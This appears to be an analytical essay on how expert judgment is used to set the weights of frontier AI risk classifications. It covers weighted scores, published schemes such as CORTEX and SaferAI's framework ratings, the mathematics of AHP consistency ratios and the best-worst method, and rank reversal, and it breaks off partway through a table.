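# Using expert judgment to weight frontier AI risk factors: how reliable are the methods?

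## What weights do in an AI risk classification

An AI risk classification sorts AI models, or the risks they pose, into levels such as "moderate" and "high". Regulators and companies use the levels to decide which models need closer testing, tighter security or a delay before release. These models are mostly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. A model's level depends on several risk factors, such as how much it could help an attacker, how long it can work without supervision and how many people use it. A scheme that adds these factors into one score needs a weight for each, which is a number that sets how much the factor counts.

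Weights mostly come from somebody's judgment. The worst harms that people fear from frontier models have happened too rarely, or never, so accident records can't supply the weights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also describes a "lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field. These problems explain the interest in expert elicitation, the use of formal procedures to obtain and record what experts think. One common procedure, the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), turns experts' pairwise comparisons of factors into weights. Another is re-scoring, where experts give a judgment again after someone points out a contradiction or shows them their colleagues' answers. How far anyone should trust the resulting numbers depends on what a weight is, which a small example can show.

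### A score with three factors

Suppose assessors rate each model from 0 to 1 on help to attackers (*h*), autonomy (*a*) and reach, meaning the number of users (*r*). The score is a weighted sum,

*S* = *w*ₕ*h* + *w*ₐ*a* + *w*ᵣ*r*,

with weights that add up to 1. A score of 0.60 or more puts a model in the upper of two levels. Here are two invented models under two sets of weights, given in the order help, autonomy, reach.

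| | Help | Autonomy | Reach | Score at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score at 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.62 (upper) | 0.54 (lower) |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.52 (lower) | 0.64 (upper) |

The models trade places, although neither model has changed. A much smaller shift in weight would have been enough to put Model A below the cut-off. Moving an amount *d* of weight from help to autonomy changes any model's score by *d* × (*a* − *h*). For Model A the change is −0.4*d*, so its score, which is 0.02 above the cut-off, falls below it once *d* passes 0.05. Two competent experts could easily differ by that much. The score of a model with equal ratings for help and autonomy would not change at all. Weights matter most for models that have uneven ratings and score near a cut-off. If one model rates at least as high as another on every factor, no set of weights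 can give it a lower score.

Adding also lets a low rating on one factor offset a high rating on another. A model that gives attackers the greatest possible help, but has no autonomy and almost no users, scores 0.50 under the first set of weights and stays in the lower level. Some people would find that absurd. The assessors could prevent it within an additive score only by raising the weight on help to attackers to at least 0.60, which would change the result for every other model too.

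### "How important is autonomy?"

Suppose the assessors measure autonomy by the longest task, in working days, that a model can finish unaided. If zero days rates 0 and ten days rates 1, Model A's rating of 0.4 means four days and Model B's 0.9 means nine. With a weight of 0.5 on autonomy, each extra day adds 0.05 to the score, the same amount that one sixth of the range of help adds with a weight of 0.3. The weights therefore set an exchange rate between autonomy and help.

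Now the assessors decide that ten days is too low a ceiling for the autonomy scale and raise it to 40, keeping the weights at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Model A's autonomy rating drops to 0.1 and Model B's to 0.225. Model B used to lead by 0.64 to 0.54, but now Model A leads by 0.39 to 0.30. Lowering the cut-off cannot fix this, because the models have changed order. To keep the old trade-off between autonomy and the other factors, the assessors would have to multiply the autonomy weight by four and then rescale all three weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.12, 0.80 and 0.08.

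The same opinion about risk can correspond to a weight of 0.5 for autonomy if the scale runs to ten days of unaided work, and 0.8 if it runs to forty. "How important is autonomy?" therefore has no definite answer until somebody states the range. Experts who aren't given a range have to imagine one, and if they imagine different ranges, their weights will differ even when they agree about the risk. An answerable question states both ends of both scales, such as "Is a rise from zero to ten days of unaided work worse than a rise from ten thousand users to a hundred million, and by how much?" This is also a practical problem for frontier AI, because the top of the autonomy scale has to move whenever the models improve.

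### Trade-offs, forecasts and the weight of an expert

The organisers of a panel may ask its members for a value trade-off, such as how much economic damage or lost privacy would be as bad as one death. People can answer such questions carelessly or inconsistently, and they can change their minds after reflection, but no later event will show that one answer was true and another false. It therefore matters who gets to answer. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, argues that governments and public deliberation, rather than private companies, should settle how much risk society accepts.

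Unlike a weight, an estimate of a harm's probability or size can eventually be checked against what happens. For example, experts might estimate how likely a given model is to help someone carry out a damaging cyberattack within a year, and how much the attack would cost. One attack does not refute a forecast of 5%, but over many forecasts an analyst can compare the stated probabilities with how often the events occurred. Surveys of AI experts often ask for judgments of this sort. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, asked 272 experts to judge AI risks against described levels of harm.

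"Weight" can also mean how much each expert counts. An analyst who has a probability from each of ten experts can average them equally or let some experts count for more. These weights apply to people and do not belong in the sum of risk factors. The analyst can test them by asking the experts questions with known answers, giving more weight to those who do well, and checking whether the weighted average then forecasts outcomes better than the plain one. If it did, that would be a reason to trust those experts' probabilities, but not to let their values count for more than anyone else's.

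A factor weight usually combines a factual judgment with a value judgment. If the score is meant to track expected harm, the weight on autonomy depends on a factual question (how much extra harm follows from ten more days of unaided work) and a value question (how bad that kind of harm is compared with other kinds). An expert who answers "0.3" gives one number for both. If the classification later looks wrong, nobody can tell from that number whether the expert misjudged the danger or cared about different things. Asking the two questions separately takes longer, but the factual answer can then be scored for accuracy.

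### Schemes with published weights

People who design AI risk classifications have tended to choose the weights themselves. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, from leaks of personal data to deepfakes, drawn from more than 1,200 recorded incidents. It multiplies likelihood by impact and passes the product through a curve to get a severity between 0 and 1. Severity has a weight of 0.35 in the total score. The sensitivity of the setting, the strictness of the rules that apply, and the risk that remains after safeguards have weights of 0.15 each. Technical exposure and exposure through the place of deployment have 0.10 each. A total of 0.70 counts as "high" and 0.85 as "critical".

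Muhammad and colleagues call this a balanced profile for public-facing systems and allow users to change it. They don't report using an expert panel to set the weights. In their worked example, a general-purpose chat assistant, the five components other than severity are the same for all 29 vulnerabilities and together contribute 0.44 to the score. A vulnerability with a likelihood of zero therefore still scores 0.44, which is rated "low" rather than "minimal". The worst possible vulnerability scores 0.77, so none can be rated "critical" under these weights.

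Groups that score near the "high" threshold can change level when the weights change. Six of the 29 groups, including false outputs and manipulated training labels, score 0.705. If all six components have equal weight, these groups fall to 0.686, one level down. Across all 29 groups, equal weights reduce the number rated "high" from fourteen to seven and raise the two "low" groups to "moderate". Muhammad and colleagues' simulations vary the likelihoods, impacts and other inputs but hold the weights fixed.

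CORTEX also illustrates range dependence. It gives severity a weight of 0.35 and the sensitivity of the setting a weight of 0.15, a ratio of a little more than two. But severity can run from 0 to 0.95, while the default range for sensitivity in general-purpose AI is only 0.6 to 0.9. Severity can therefore move the total by 0.33 and sensitivity by 0.045, a ratio of about seven. Muhammad and colleagues intend the curve that converts the product of likelihood and impact into severity to make high-risk combinations stand out, but it is steepest at the bottom. Raising the product from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to severity, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds 0.04. The trade-off between severity and the other factors therefore varies along the scale, which the single weight of 0.35 does not show.

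SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' safety frameworks, uses another form of weights. These frameworks are published policies that set out how a company will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates twelve of them on 65 criteria. The ratings apply to the documents, so a high rating does not mean that a company's models are safe. The weights are nested percentages. Risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance count for 25% each, and each splits into parts that split again. Covering the known risks in the literature is half of a part worth 40% of risk identification, so it counts for 5% of the total (0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50). Having a way to feed the results of adversarial testing into risk models is one layer deeper and counts for 0.6%. The first criterion therefore counts about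 eight times as much as the second, and an assessor who fills in the percentages layer by layer could easily set that ratio without ever considering it.

Stelling and colleagues set the weights without an outside panel and acknowledge that the percentages reflect their own assessment of how important each criterion is. They reduce the subjectivity of the ratings by having several researchers review them and by publishing the reasons for each. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, against a median of 18%. If governance were weighted at 15% and risk analysis at 35%, OpenAI would lead by about a point. Cohere's last place, with 8%, is much less sensitive to the weights because the company is at or near the bottom on all four dimensions.

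*AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring the risks of AI agents, has a setting that weights each dimension equally. Equal weights are still weights, and they make the result depend on how the list of factors was drawn up. If reach in the three-factor score were split into business users and private users, and all four items were weighted equally, reach would go from a third of the total to a half. Equal weights are easier to defend where the gaps between scores are large. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a score for language models in finance, describes its default weights as "practitioner-informed but not empirically derived". Its headline results use equal weights instead, on the ground that no plausible weights would reverse the gap between the frontier models and an openly downloadable baseline. That argument applies only to this comparison and doesn't help to classify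 a model whose score is near a cut-off.

### Schemes without weights

A scheme can classify risk without a weighted sum. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses the highest risk level that assessors assign anywhere in the assessment as the overall indicator. Under that rule, a model that gave attackers the greatest possible help but had no users would get the highest rating. The rule needs no weights, but whoever defines the levels must still make a value trade-off, because "high" for a privacy harm has to be about as bad as "high" for a weapons harm.

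The European Union's AI Act leaves officials to decide how to combine risk factors. Models above a set threshold count as posing systemic risk, and the Commission may designate others that it finds equivalent. Annex XIII, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), lists what the Commission "shall take into account", beginning with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of computation used in training. The Commission's summary also mentions evaluations of capabilities, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The annex assigns no weights to these criteria. Recital 111, which explains the designation power, calls for "an overall assessment of the criteria".

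Classifying systems without stated weights has some advantages. Officials can respond to combinations that no sum would capture, such as a modest model with an unusual tool and a huge number of users, and they avoid claiming a precision that nobody could defend. But every designation still implies how much one factor, such as the number of users, counts relative to another, such as capability. If officials don't state those weights, a company cannot predict the decision, and two officials with the same facts may decide differently without being able to tell where they disagree.

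Caputo and colleagues define a risk tier as a category based on expected harm, with mitigations that companies prepare in advance for any system that falls into it. Assigning a tier requires estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. Autonomy and reach matter only through their effect on these estimates, so experts don't need to weight them separately. Most of the judgments are therefore factual and can be corrected against outcomes.

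Value judgments remain in the cut-offs, which Caputo and colleagues tie to society's tolerance for risk, and in the scale of severity. They suggest measuring harm in lives lost, economic damage or other units, but putting a costly cyberattack and a deadly pathogen on one scale requires an exchange rate between money and lives. They also find it unclear how to weigh a benefit such as a rise in national income against the deaths expected from a terrorist attack.

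The approach also requires numbers that may not exist. Caputo and colleagues accept that the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate and that damage to fundamental rights may be inherently qualitative. For such risks they would base tiers on scenarios or, where scenarios also fail, on capabilities. They would add safety buffers that are larger for higher tiers and for larger measurement errors, so that a borderline system is not placed in the tier below. The tiers for the risks that worry people most may therefore end up depending on model properties, and developers of the classification would again have to decide how to combine them.

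### Weights from expert panels

It is hard to find a frontier AI classification that took its weights from AHP, named its human panel and published a consistency ratio (AHP's measure of how far a set of comparisons contradicts itself). CORTEX, the framework ratings and *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* report no validation of their weights against outcomes. *CM-LRS* recommends AHP as one option for firms that want their own weights, which would take 21 comparisons per expert for its seven dimensions, but it did not use AHP for its headline results.

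The closest examples replace the experts with software. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) derives weights for ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which security staff train. A language model takes the place of the panel, making the comparisons and giving reasons for them, and the framework accepts the weights once the consistency ratio is low enough. *PSI-Delphi* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) proposes a synthetic panel for the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds with feedback in between. The synthetic panel is meant for problems that have no "objective ground truth". Both procedures are easy to repeat and leave a written record, but neither repetition nor a low consistency ratio is evidence that the weights are right. If a panel, human or simulated, overrates autonomy by the same factor in every comparison,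 its judgments will be as consistent as if it had rated autonomy correctly.

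## The mathematics of pairwise comparison and the consistency test

With the analytic hierarchy process, experts don't have to state weights directly. Thomas Saaty introduced it in 1977 as a general method for making decisions. It places a goal at the top of a hierarchy, criteria below it and options at the bottom, and people compare the items at each level two at a time. If a risk classification already has ratings for its models, experts need to compare only the risk factors.

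### From comparisons to weights

For each pair of factors, the expert decides which matters more and how many times more, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means "equal", 3 "moderate", 5 "strong", 7 "very strong" and 9 "extreme", and the even numbers fall in between. Rezaei (2026), in *Best-Worst Method*, traces the short scale to the idea that people can reliably tell apart only a few levels of intensity. The scale also assumes that no item outweighs another by much more than a factor of ten, which may not hold for AI risk factors. When the autonomy scale in the three-factor example grew from ten days to forty, the weights that kept the old trade-offs were 0.12, 0.80 for autonomy and 0.08 for reach. Autonomy then counts ten times as much as reach, and an expert who believes this cannot express it on a scale that stops at 9.

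An expert comparing the same three factors says that help to attackers is 3 times as important as autonomy, that autonomy is 3 times as important as reach, and that help to attackers is 2 times as important as reach. AHP arranges these answers in a table called a reciprocal matrix, where each entry gives the importance of the row's factor as a multiple of the column's.

| | Help | Autonomy | Reach |
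|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reach | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The expert supplies only the three numbers above the diagonal. The diagonal compares each factor with itself, and the entries below it are reciprocals of those above. In general, *n* factors require *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons.

These answers contradict each other. If help is 3 times as important as autonomy, and autonomy is 3 times as important as reach, then help should be 9 times as important as reach, but the expert said 2. If the expert had said 9, the table would be consistent, meaning that every direct comparison matches the indirect ones. The weights would then be in the proportions 9 to 3 to 1. No set of weights reproduces all three of the expert's actual answers, so the analyst needs a rule for finding a compromise.

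The simpler rule uses the geometric mean. The analyst multiplies the entries in each row, takes the *n*th root and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Here the row products are 6, 1 and 1/6, and their cube roots are 1.82, 1 and 0.55. Dividing each root by their sum gives weights of 0.54 for help, 0.30 for autonomy and 0.16 for reach.

Saaty preferred the principal eigenvector. Multiplying any entry in the table by the weight of its column's factor gives an estimate of the weight of its row's factor. In a consistent table, the *n* estimates in a row are equal, so they add up to *n* times the weight. In an inconsistent table, they differ. The eigenvector is the set of positive weights for which the estimates in every row add up to the same multiple of that row's weight. That multiple is the principal eigenvalue, λmax. In the example, the row for help adds up to 0.54 + 3 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.16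 = 1.76, which is 3.26 times 0.54, and the other two rows give the same multiple. The two rules always produce the same weights for three factors but can differ for four or more.

Specialists have long disagreed about whether the eigenvector or the geometric mean is the better rule. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation*, list several objections to the eigenvector, including that its weights may change if experts state how many times less important a factor is instead of how many times more, and that another set of weights sometimes fits one comparison better and none worse. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, defend the eigenvector. They argue that only it properly accounts for indirect comparisons, because it follows chains of two or more steps through the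 table, and that the geometric mean can therefore put factors in the wrong order. In practice the choice seems to matter little. Mazurek and Kułakowski (2019), in *Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation*, simulated hundreds of thousands of tables with three to nine items and found that the two rules respected the stated judgments almost equally often.

The wording of the question matters more. Saaty and colleagues insist that AHP weights represent importance and object to treating them as "scaling constants" that depend on the range of each factor. But in a weighted sum, the ranges matter whatever the expert had in mind, so pairwise questions have to state them too.

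### The consistency ratio

Saaty proved that λmax equals *n* when a table is consistent and exceeds *n* otherwise. His consistency index measures the excess:

CI = (λmax − *n*) / (*n* − 1).

The consistency index for the example is (3.257 − 3)/2, or 0.128. Saaty judged whether an index was large by comparing it with the average for randomly filled tables, called the random index. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) describes how a computer generates many such tables, drawing each entry above the diagonal at random from the scale and its reciprocals, and averages their consistency indices. Saaty's random index is 0.58 for three items and 1.45 for nine. The consistency ratio is the consistency index divided by the random index, which here is 0.128/0.58, or 0.22. The usual limit is 0.1, so the table fails. It would also fail with the random index of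 0.525 that Tu and colleagues use, which gives a ratio of 0.24.

Some tolerance of inconsistency is unavoidable. Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, note that only 343 of the roughly 24 million possible tables for four items on Saaty's scale, or about one in 70,000, are perfectly consistent.

For three factors, λmax = 1 + *t* + 1/*t*, where *t* is the cube root of the indirect comparison divided by the direct one. In the example, the indirect comparison of help with reach is 9 (3 × 3) and the direct one is 2, so *t* is the cube root of 4.5. The consistency ratio stays within the 0.1 limit as long as the direct and indirect answers differ by a factor of no more than about 2.8. An expert who had answered 3, 3 and 4 would therefore have passed, although the first two answers imply that the third should be 9.

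Saaty first proposed, as a rule of thumb, accepting any table with a consistency index of up to 0.1. According to Obata and Shiraishi, this threshold "had no theoretical basis". After critics asked whether the same number could suit tables of every size, Saaty introduced the division by the random index but kept the 0.1 limit. *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) explains that a ratio of 0.1 means a table has a tenth of the inconsistency of a random one.

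Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz (2013), in *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold*, call the rule heuristic but point to a 1982 statistical analysis by Luis Vargas that supports it. They also report that Saaty later recommended stricter limits for small tables, 0.05 for three items and 0.08 for four. Dividing by the random index may not make tables of different sizes comparable. Obata and Shiraishi argue that a single limit has no clear meaning across sizes until someone defines what makes a small table and a large one equally inconsistent. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) finds that when experts skip some comparisons, even the pattern of the gaps affects how many random tables pass, which "might question the validity of the 10% rule".

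Being ten times more consistent than a random number generator is not a high standard for an expert. Meeting it shows that the expert paid attention and had some stable opinion. If a table fails the test, that is a good reason to go back and ask the expert what they meant.

### Repairing a failed table

An analyst can make the example pass the consistency test by changing any one of the three answers. The last column applies the weights to Model A from the earlier example, which has ratings of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 and needs a score of 0.60 to reach the upper level.

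| Change | Help | Autonomy | Reach | Consistency ratio | Score of Model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Help over reach, from 2 to 9 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Help over autonomy, from 3 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Autonomy over reach, from 3 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

All three repairs meet even the stricter limit of 0.05. If the expert decides that help and autonomy are equally important, autonomy becomes the heaviest factor and Model A drops to the lower level. Lowering the rating of autonomy over reach to 1 keeps help as the heaviest factor but gives reach more weight than autonomy. The consistency ratio cannot show which answer was wrong, because with three factors it depends only on the mismatch of 4.5 between the direct and indirect comparisons, and correcting any of the three answers would reduce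 it.

The repair with the lowest consistency ratio raises help over reach to 9, but it requires the expert to accept that two "moderate" differences make an "extreme" one. Garuti (2018), in *Reflections on Common Misunderstanding When Using AHP*, says they should accept this, since the scale consists of ratios and 3 times 3 is 9. The arithmetic is right, but an expert who chose "moderate" may not have meant "three times", and in that case the contradiction comes from translating words into numbers.

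Algorithms can find repairs for larger tables. The one by Bozóki and colleagues finds the smallest number of comparisons that must change to bring the table within the limit. They reason that a few bad entries probably reflect a lapse of attention or a typing error, so the analyst should ask the expert about those entries again. If the expert stands by them, the expert has to redo the whole table. The algorithm can also list every repair that needs only that minimum number of changes. In the example, all three repairs need one change, so the analyst can't choose between them by counting changes.

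Other programs change the table without the expert's approval. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, advise caution because the expert has no control over the result. They cite experiments in which people preferred the weights from their unrepaired answers. Even a program that only suggests changes can pressure experts to accept a ranking they don't want. One argument for repair comes from simulations, cited by Tu and colleagues, in which high inconsistency led to wrong choices. However, they add that reducing inconsistency does not always bring the weights closer to the true ones.

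Ishizaka and Siraj propose warning experts while they are still answering. For *n* factors, any *n* − 1 comparisons that link them all imply the rest, so once an expert has given these, the program calculates what each further answer should be and flags any that is too far off. In one of their examples, item 1 is 2 times as important as item 2 and 6 times as important as item 3, so item 2 should be 3 times as important as item 3. The expert answers 5. A tolerance of 20% either way gives a range of 4 to 6, which excludes 3, so the program flags the answer. The expert can then lower it to 3, revise the earlier answers, or change nothing. From simulations, Ishizaka and Siraj recommend tolerances of about 63% for three items, falling to 55% for nine. They chose these figures to keep most tables below a ratio of 0.1, so the prompts are no better justified than that limit.

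With live prompts, the outcome may also depend on which comparisons the expert enters first, as Ishizaka and Siraj acknowledge. For the contradictory expert, the order could decide which factor ranks highest. If the expert starts with help over autonomy and autonomy over reach, the program calculates 9 for help over reach, and accepting that value gives help a weight of 0.69. If the expert starts with the two comparisons that involve reach, the program calculates that help is only two thirds as important as autonomy, and accepting that value gives autonomy a weight of 0.50 and help 0.33.

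An incomplete table also needs its own random index. Csató and Bozóki (2026), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, follow a person comparing six summer houses. After seven of the fifteen comparisons, the correct random index is only 0.271, compared with the usual 1.249, because the calculation fills the gaps with the values that least contradict the known answers. With the correct index, the consistency ratio jumps at the seventh answer, which the person could have reconsidered at once. With the usual index, the ratio appears to stay below 0.1 throughout. A check at the end would also have missed the jump, because the finished table passes.

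### Consistent and wrong

In an example from Garuti, three bars have the same length, so each should get a weight of one third. One judge calls A and B equal, B and C equal, and A twice as long as C. These answers contradict each other, with a consistency ratio of 0.05, and give weights of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. Another judge calls A twice as long as B and twice as long as C, and B and C equal. These answers are perfectly consistent, with a ratio of 0, but give weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The errors in the consistent judge's weights add up to 0.33, about twice the inconsistent judge's 0.16. Garuti, who is defending the consistency ratio, calls it "just a thermometer not a goal".

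The example comes from a criticism by Waldemar Koczkodaj and Jacek Szybowski, who objected that a judge can call one of two equal bars twice as long as the other and still get an acceptable ratio. Garuti replies that what matters is the error in the final weights, and that the other comparisons in a table reduce the effect of a single bad one. With nine equal bars, a judge can call one of them 8 times as long as another and still get a ratio of only 0.04. The weight of the overrated bar rises from 0.11 to 0.17, which Garuti considers close enough. It may not be close enough for a risk classification, since a shift of 0.05 from help to autonomy was enough to put Model A on the edge of the lower level. Garuti also thinks the limit of 0.1 may be too lax and suggests 0.06 or 0.07 for tables with more than three items.

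The consistency test cannot detect a steady bias, such as overrating autonomy by the same factor every time, because the bias shifts direct and indirect comparisons equally.

### Weights that reverse the expert's own order

A table can pass the consistency test and still produce weights that contradict the expert's judgments. *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities* (Bana e Costa and Vansnick, 2008) proposes a two-part condition of order preservation. A factor that the expert considers more important must get the higher weight, and if the expert sees a bigger difference between one pair of factors than between another, the ratio of the weights must also be bigger for that pair. The paper gives tables for which the eigenvector violates this condition although other weights would satisfy it. One of them has four items and passes the test with a consistency ratio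 of 0.05.

| Pair | Expert's ratio | Ratio of eigenvector weights | Ratio of alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 over item 4 | 9.5 | 13 | 12 |
| Item 2 over item 4 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Item 3 over item 4 | 5 | 3.39 | 4 |
| Item 1 over item 3 | 4 | 3.83 | 3 |
| Item 2 over item 3 | 3 | 2.06 | 2 |
| Item 1 over item 2 | 2.5 | 1.86 | 1.5 |

The expert judged the ratio between items 3 and 4 to be larger than the ratio between items 1 and 3. The eigenvector weights (0.533, 0.287, 0.139 and 0.041) reverse that order, and so do the geometric mean weights, which are almost the same. The alternative weights (0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04) keep the expert's order throughout the table, but they fit four of the six stated ratios less well than the eigenvector weights do.

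Some tables have no order-preserving weights, and the consistency ratio does not reveal this. In another of Bana e Costa and Vansnick's examples, the expert's answers require *w*₁/*w*₃ > *w*₂/*w*₄ and *w*₃/*w*₄ > *w*₁/*w*₂. Multiplying the two left-hand sides gives *w*₁/*w*₄, and so does multiplying the two right-hand sides, so *w*₁/*w*₄ would have to be greater than itself. This table has a consistency ratio of only 0.03, lower than the ratios of the tables that do have order-preserving weights.

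The weights sometimes reverse an expert's direct preference. Ishizaka and Siraj show a table of five items, with a consistency ratio of 0.07, in which the expert calls item *b* twice as important as item *a*, but *a* gets a weight of 0.34 and *b* gets 0.31. They add that such local contradictions can also cause rank reversal, where deleting one item swaps the order of two others.

Saaty and colleagues reject the order preservation condition. They argue that when judgments contradict each other, the direct comparison of two items is only part of the evidence, and the indirect comparisons may rightly outweigh it. In their view, forcing the weights to follow the direct comparisons discards the indirect evidence and changes the expert's judgments without checking whether the expert agrees. They also say that order preservation gives wrong results in cases with known measurements.

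One of Saaty's own test cases gives some support to defenders of the eigenvector method. A judge compared the national products of seven countries, and Bana e Costa and Vansnick acknowledge that the resulting weights were remarkably close to the real shares. They still found five places where the weights violated the judge's ordering. For instance, the judge thought that the United States exceeded the Soviet Union by more (4 times) than Japan exceeded France (3 times), but the weights give ratios of 1.86 and 2.37. If the purpose is to estimate national products, accuracy matters more than preserving the judge's ordering. But a value judgment can't be checked against a true figure, and weights that reverse it misrepresent what the expert said. Since the weights in an AI risk classification usually mix facts with values, neither side's argument covers them completely.

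The two camps also disagree about what causes the violations. Ishizaka and Siraj attribute them to contradictions in the table, not to the eigenvector. *When is the condition of order preservation met?* (2018) partly supports them by proving that fully consistent answers always satisfy the condition. Tu and colleagues attribute the violations to both, because the usual rules miss order-preserving weights even where some exist. They propose a test that uses only the expert's answers and a program that finds weights with as few violations as possible. In Mazurek and Kułakowski's simulations, about 10% of the individual order requirements and 4% of the requirements about intensity failed even in tables with a consistency index below 0.10. These simulations produced contradictions by randomly disturbing the tables, so the rates for real experts could differ.

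A panel can avoid much of this argument by showing each expert the final weights and any of the expert's own answers that the weights reverse. The expert can then revise an answer or reject the weights.

### Fewer questions: the best-worst method

Full pairwise comparison becomes tiring as the list of factors grows. Seven factors require 21 comparisons, and ten require 45. Jafar Rezaei's best-worst method, introduced in 2015, needs only 2*n* − 3, which is 11 for seven factors and 17 for ten. The expert picks the most important factor (the "best") and the least important (the "worst"), then compares the best with every other factor, and every other factor with the worst, on the same 1-to-9 scale.

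A computer then looks for weights that minimize the largest mismatch with these answers. In the original version, a mismatch is the gap between a stated ratio and the corresponding ratio of weights. Several sets of weights may be equally good, so most users prefer a linear version, which usually has a single solution. If *a* is the stated ratio of the best factor to another factor, the linear version uses the gap between the best factor's weight and *a* times the other factor's weight. It treats comparisons with the worst factor the same way. For three factors, the method requires as many questions as AHP. With help as the best factor and reach as the worst, the contradictory expert's answers give weights of about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.17, close to those from AHP.

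Rezaei argues that having two reference points also reduces anchoring, the pull of a starting value on later judgments. Experts tend to underrate the importance of the other factors when comparing them with the best one and overrate it when comparing them with the worst, so using both sets of answers should cancel some of the error. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the two effects are equally strong, so that has to be tested empirically.

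In Rezaei's 2015 experiment, the best-worst method did better than AHP on consistency and several other measures. Some of the gain in consistency comes from asking for fewer comparisons. Seven factors form 35 groups of three in a full AHP table, and the judgments within each group can contradict each other. The best-worst method leaves only five such groups, one for each factor that is neither best nor worst. Having fewer groups also makes a careless answer harder to notice. Garuti counts AHP's redundant comparisons as a strength because they limit the effect of one bad answer.

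The weights can also contradict the expert's opening choice of best and worst factors. Csató (2024), in *The logarithmic least squares priorities and ordinal violations in the best-worst method*, cites simulations of how often the "best" factor fails to get the highest weight or the "worst" the lowest. This happened in 15.0% of cases with the original version, 19.2% with a version based on multiplicative errors and 0.95% with the linear one. Csató recommends applying the geometric-mean approach to the incomplete table, which produced no such cases in the same simulations but can still produce them. In one constructed example with six items, the expert rates the best item twice as important as each of the others, but rates the second item 9 times as important as the worst. The second item then gets a weight of 0.278 and the "best" only 0.265. Csató and Bozóki count only 56 such cases among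 the 134 million possible best-worst tables for six items.

### Combining several experts

A panel needs one set of weights, and AHP usually gets it by averaging the experts' comparisons with a geometric mean. An ordinary average would depend on which way round the analyst asked the question. Suppose one expert says that help is 9 times as important as autonomy and another says 1/9. The ordinary average is about 4.6 in favour of help, but if the analyst had asked about autonomy over help, it would be about 4.6 in favour of autonomy. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. Saaty and colleagues say that, for reciprocal tables, it is the only way of combining judgments that meets some fairly general conditions.

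An averaged comparison of 1 can come from two experts who both say the factors are equally important, or from two who disagree as much as the scale allows. The consistency ratio cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures contradictions within a table of comparisons, not disagreement between people. Suppose one expert weights help, autonomy and reach in the proportions 9 to 3 to 1, and a colleague gives exactly the reverse. Every averaged comparison is 1, so each factor gets a third of the weight and the group's consistency ratio is 0, although neither expert thinks the factors are equally important. Further evidence might show that one of them is right if they disagree about facts, but if they disagree about values, the average is a political compromise that nobody has negotiated.

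Critics have also asked whether the combined result respects unanimity, meaning that if every member of the group prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B. Saaty and colleagues concede that with inconsistent judgments this holds only under restrictive conditions, but they question why it should be required if the members have agreed to combine their judgments by geometric mean. That is a fair answer for a committee that knowingly chose the procedure, though a company whose model ends up in a higher tier has not agreed to it.

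A Bayesian version of the best-worst method preserves more information about how experts disagree. As Rezaei describes it, the model estimates a set of weights for each expert and one for the group, along with a parameter for how closely the individual weights cluster around the group's. It also gives a confidence level for the claim that one factor outweighs another, so a panel could report that it is 95% confident about the order of help and reach but only 55% confident about help and autonomy. These figures describe the panel's opinions, so a panel whose members share a mistake can be very confident about the wrong order.

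## Mathematics and simulation of rank reversal

So far the experts have compared only risk factors, but AHP also lets them compare the items that the factors describe, such as AI models or kinds of AI risk, two at a time under each factor. The order of two items can then change because of something that should not matter, such as the addition of a third item. Specialists call this rank reversal.

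### Belton and Gear's example

Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published the standard example in 1983. It compares three options, A, B and C (unrelated to Models A and B), on three criteria, each with a weight of one third. On the first criterion, B is 9 times as good as A or C. On the second, A is 9 times as good as B or C. On the third, A, B and C are in the ratio 8 to 9 to 1. The comparisons are perfectly consistent, so every table has a consistency ratio of 0.

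AHP's original rule, the distributive mode, divides the scores under each criterion by their total, so that they add up to 1, and then takes the weighted average. The last two columns give the results before and after D, an exact copy of B, is added.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Result without D | Result with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
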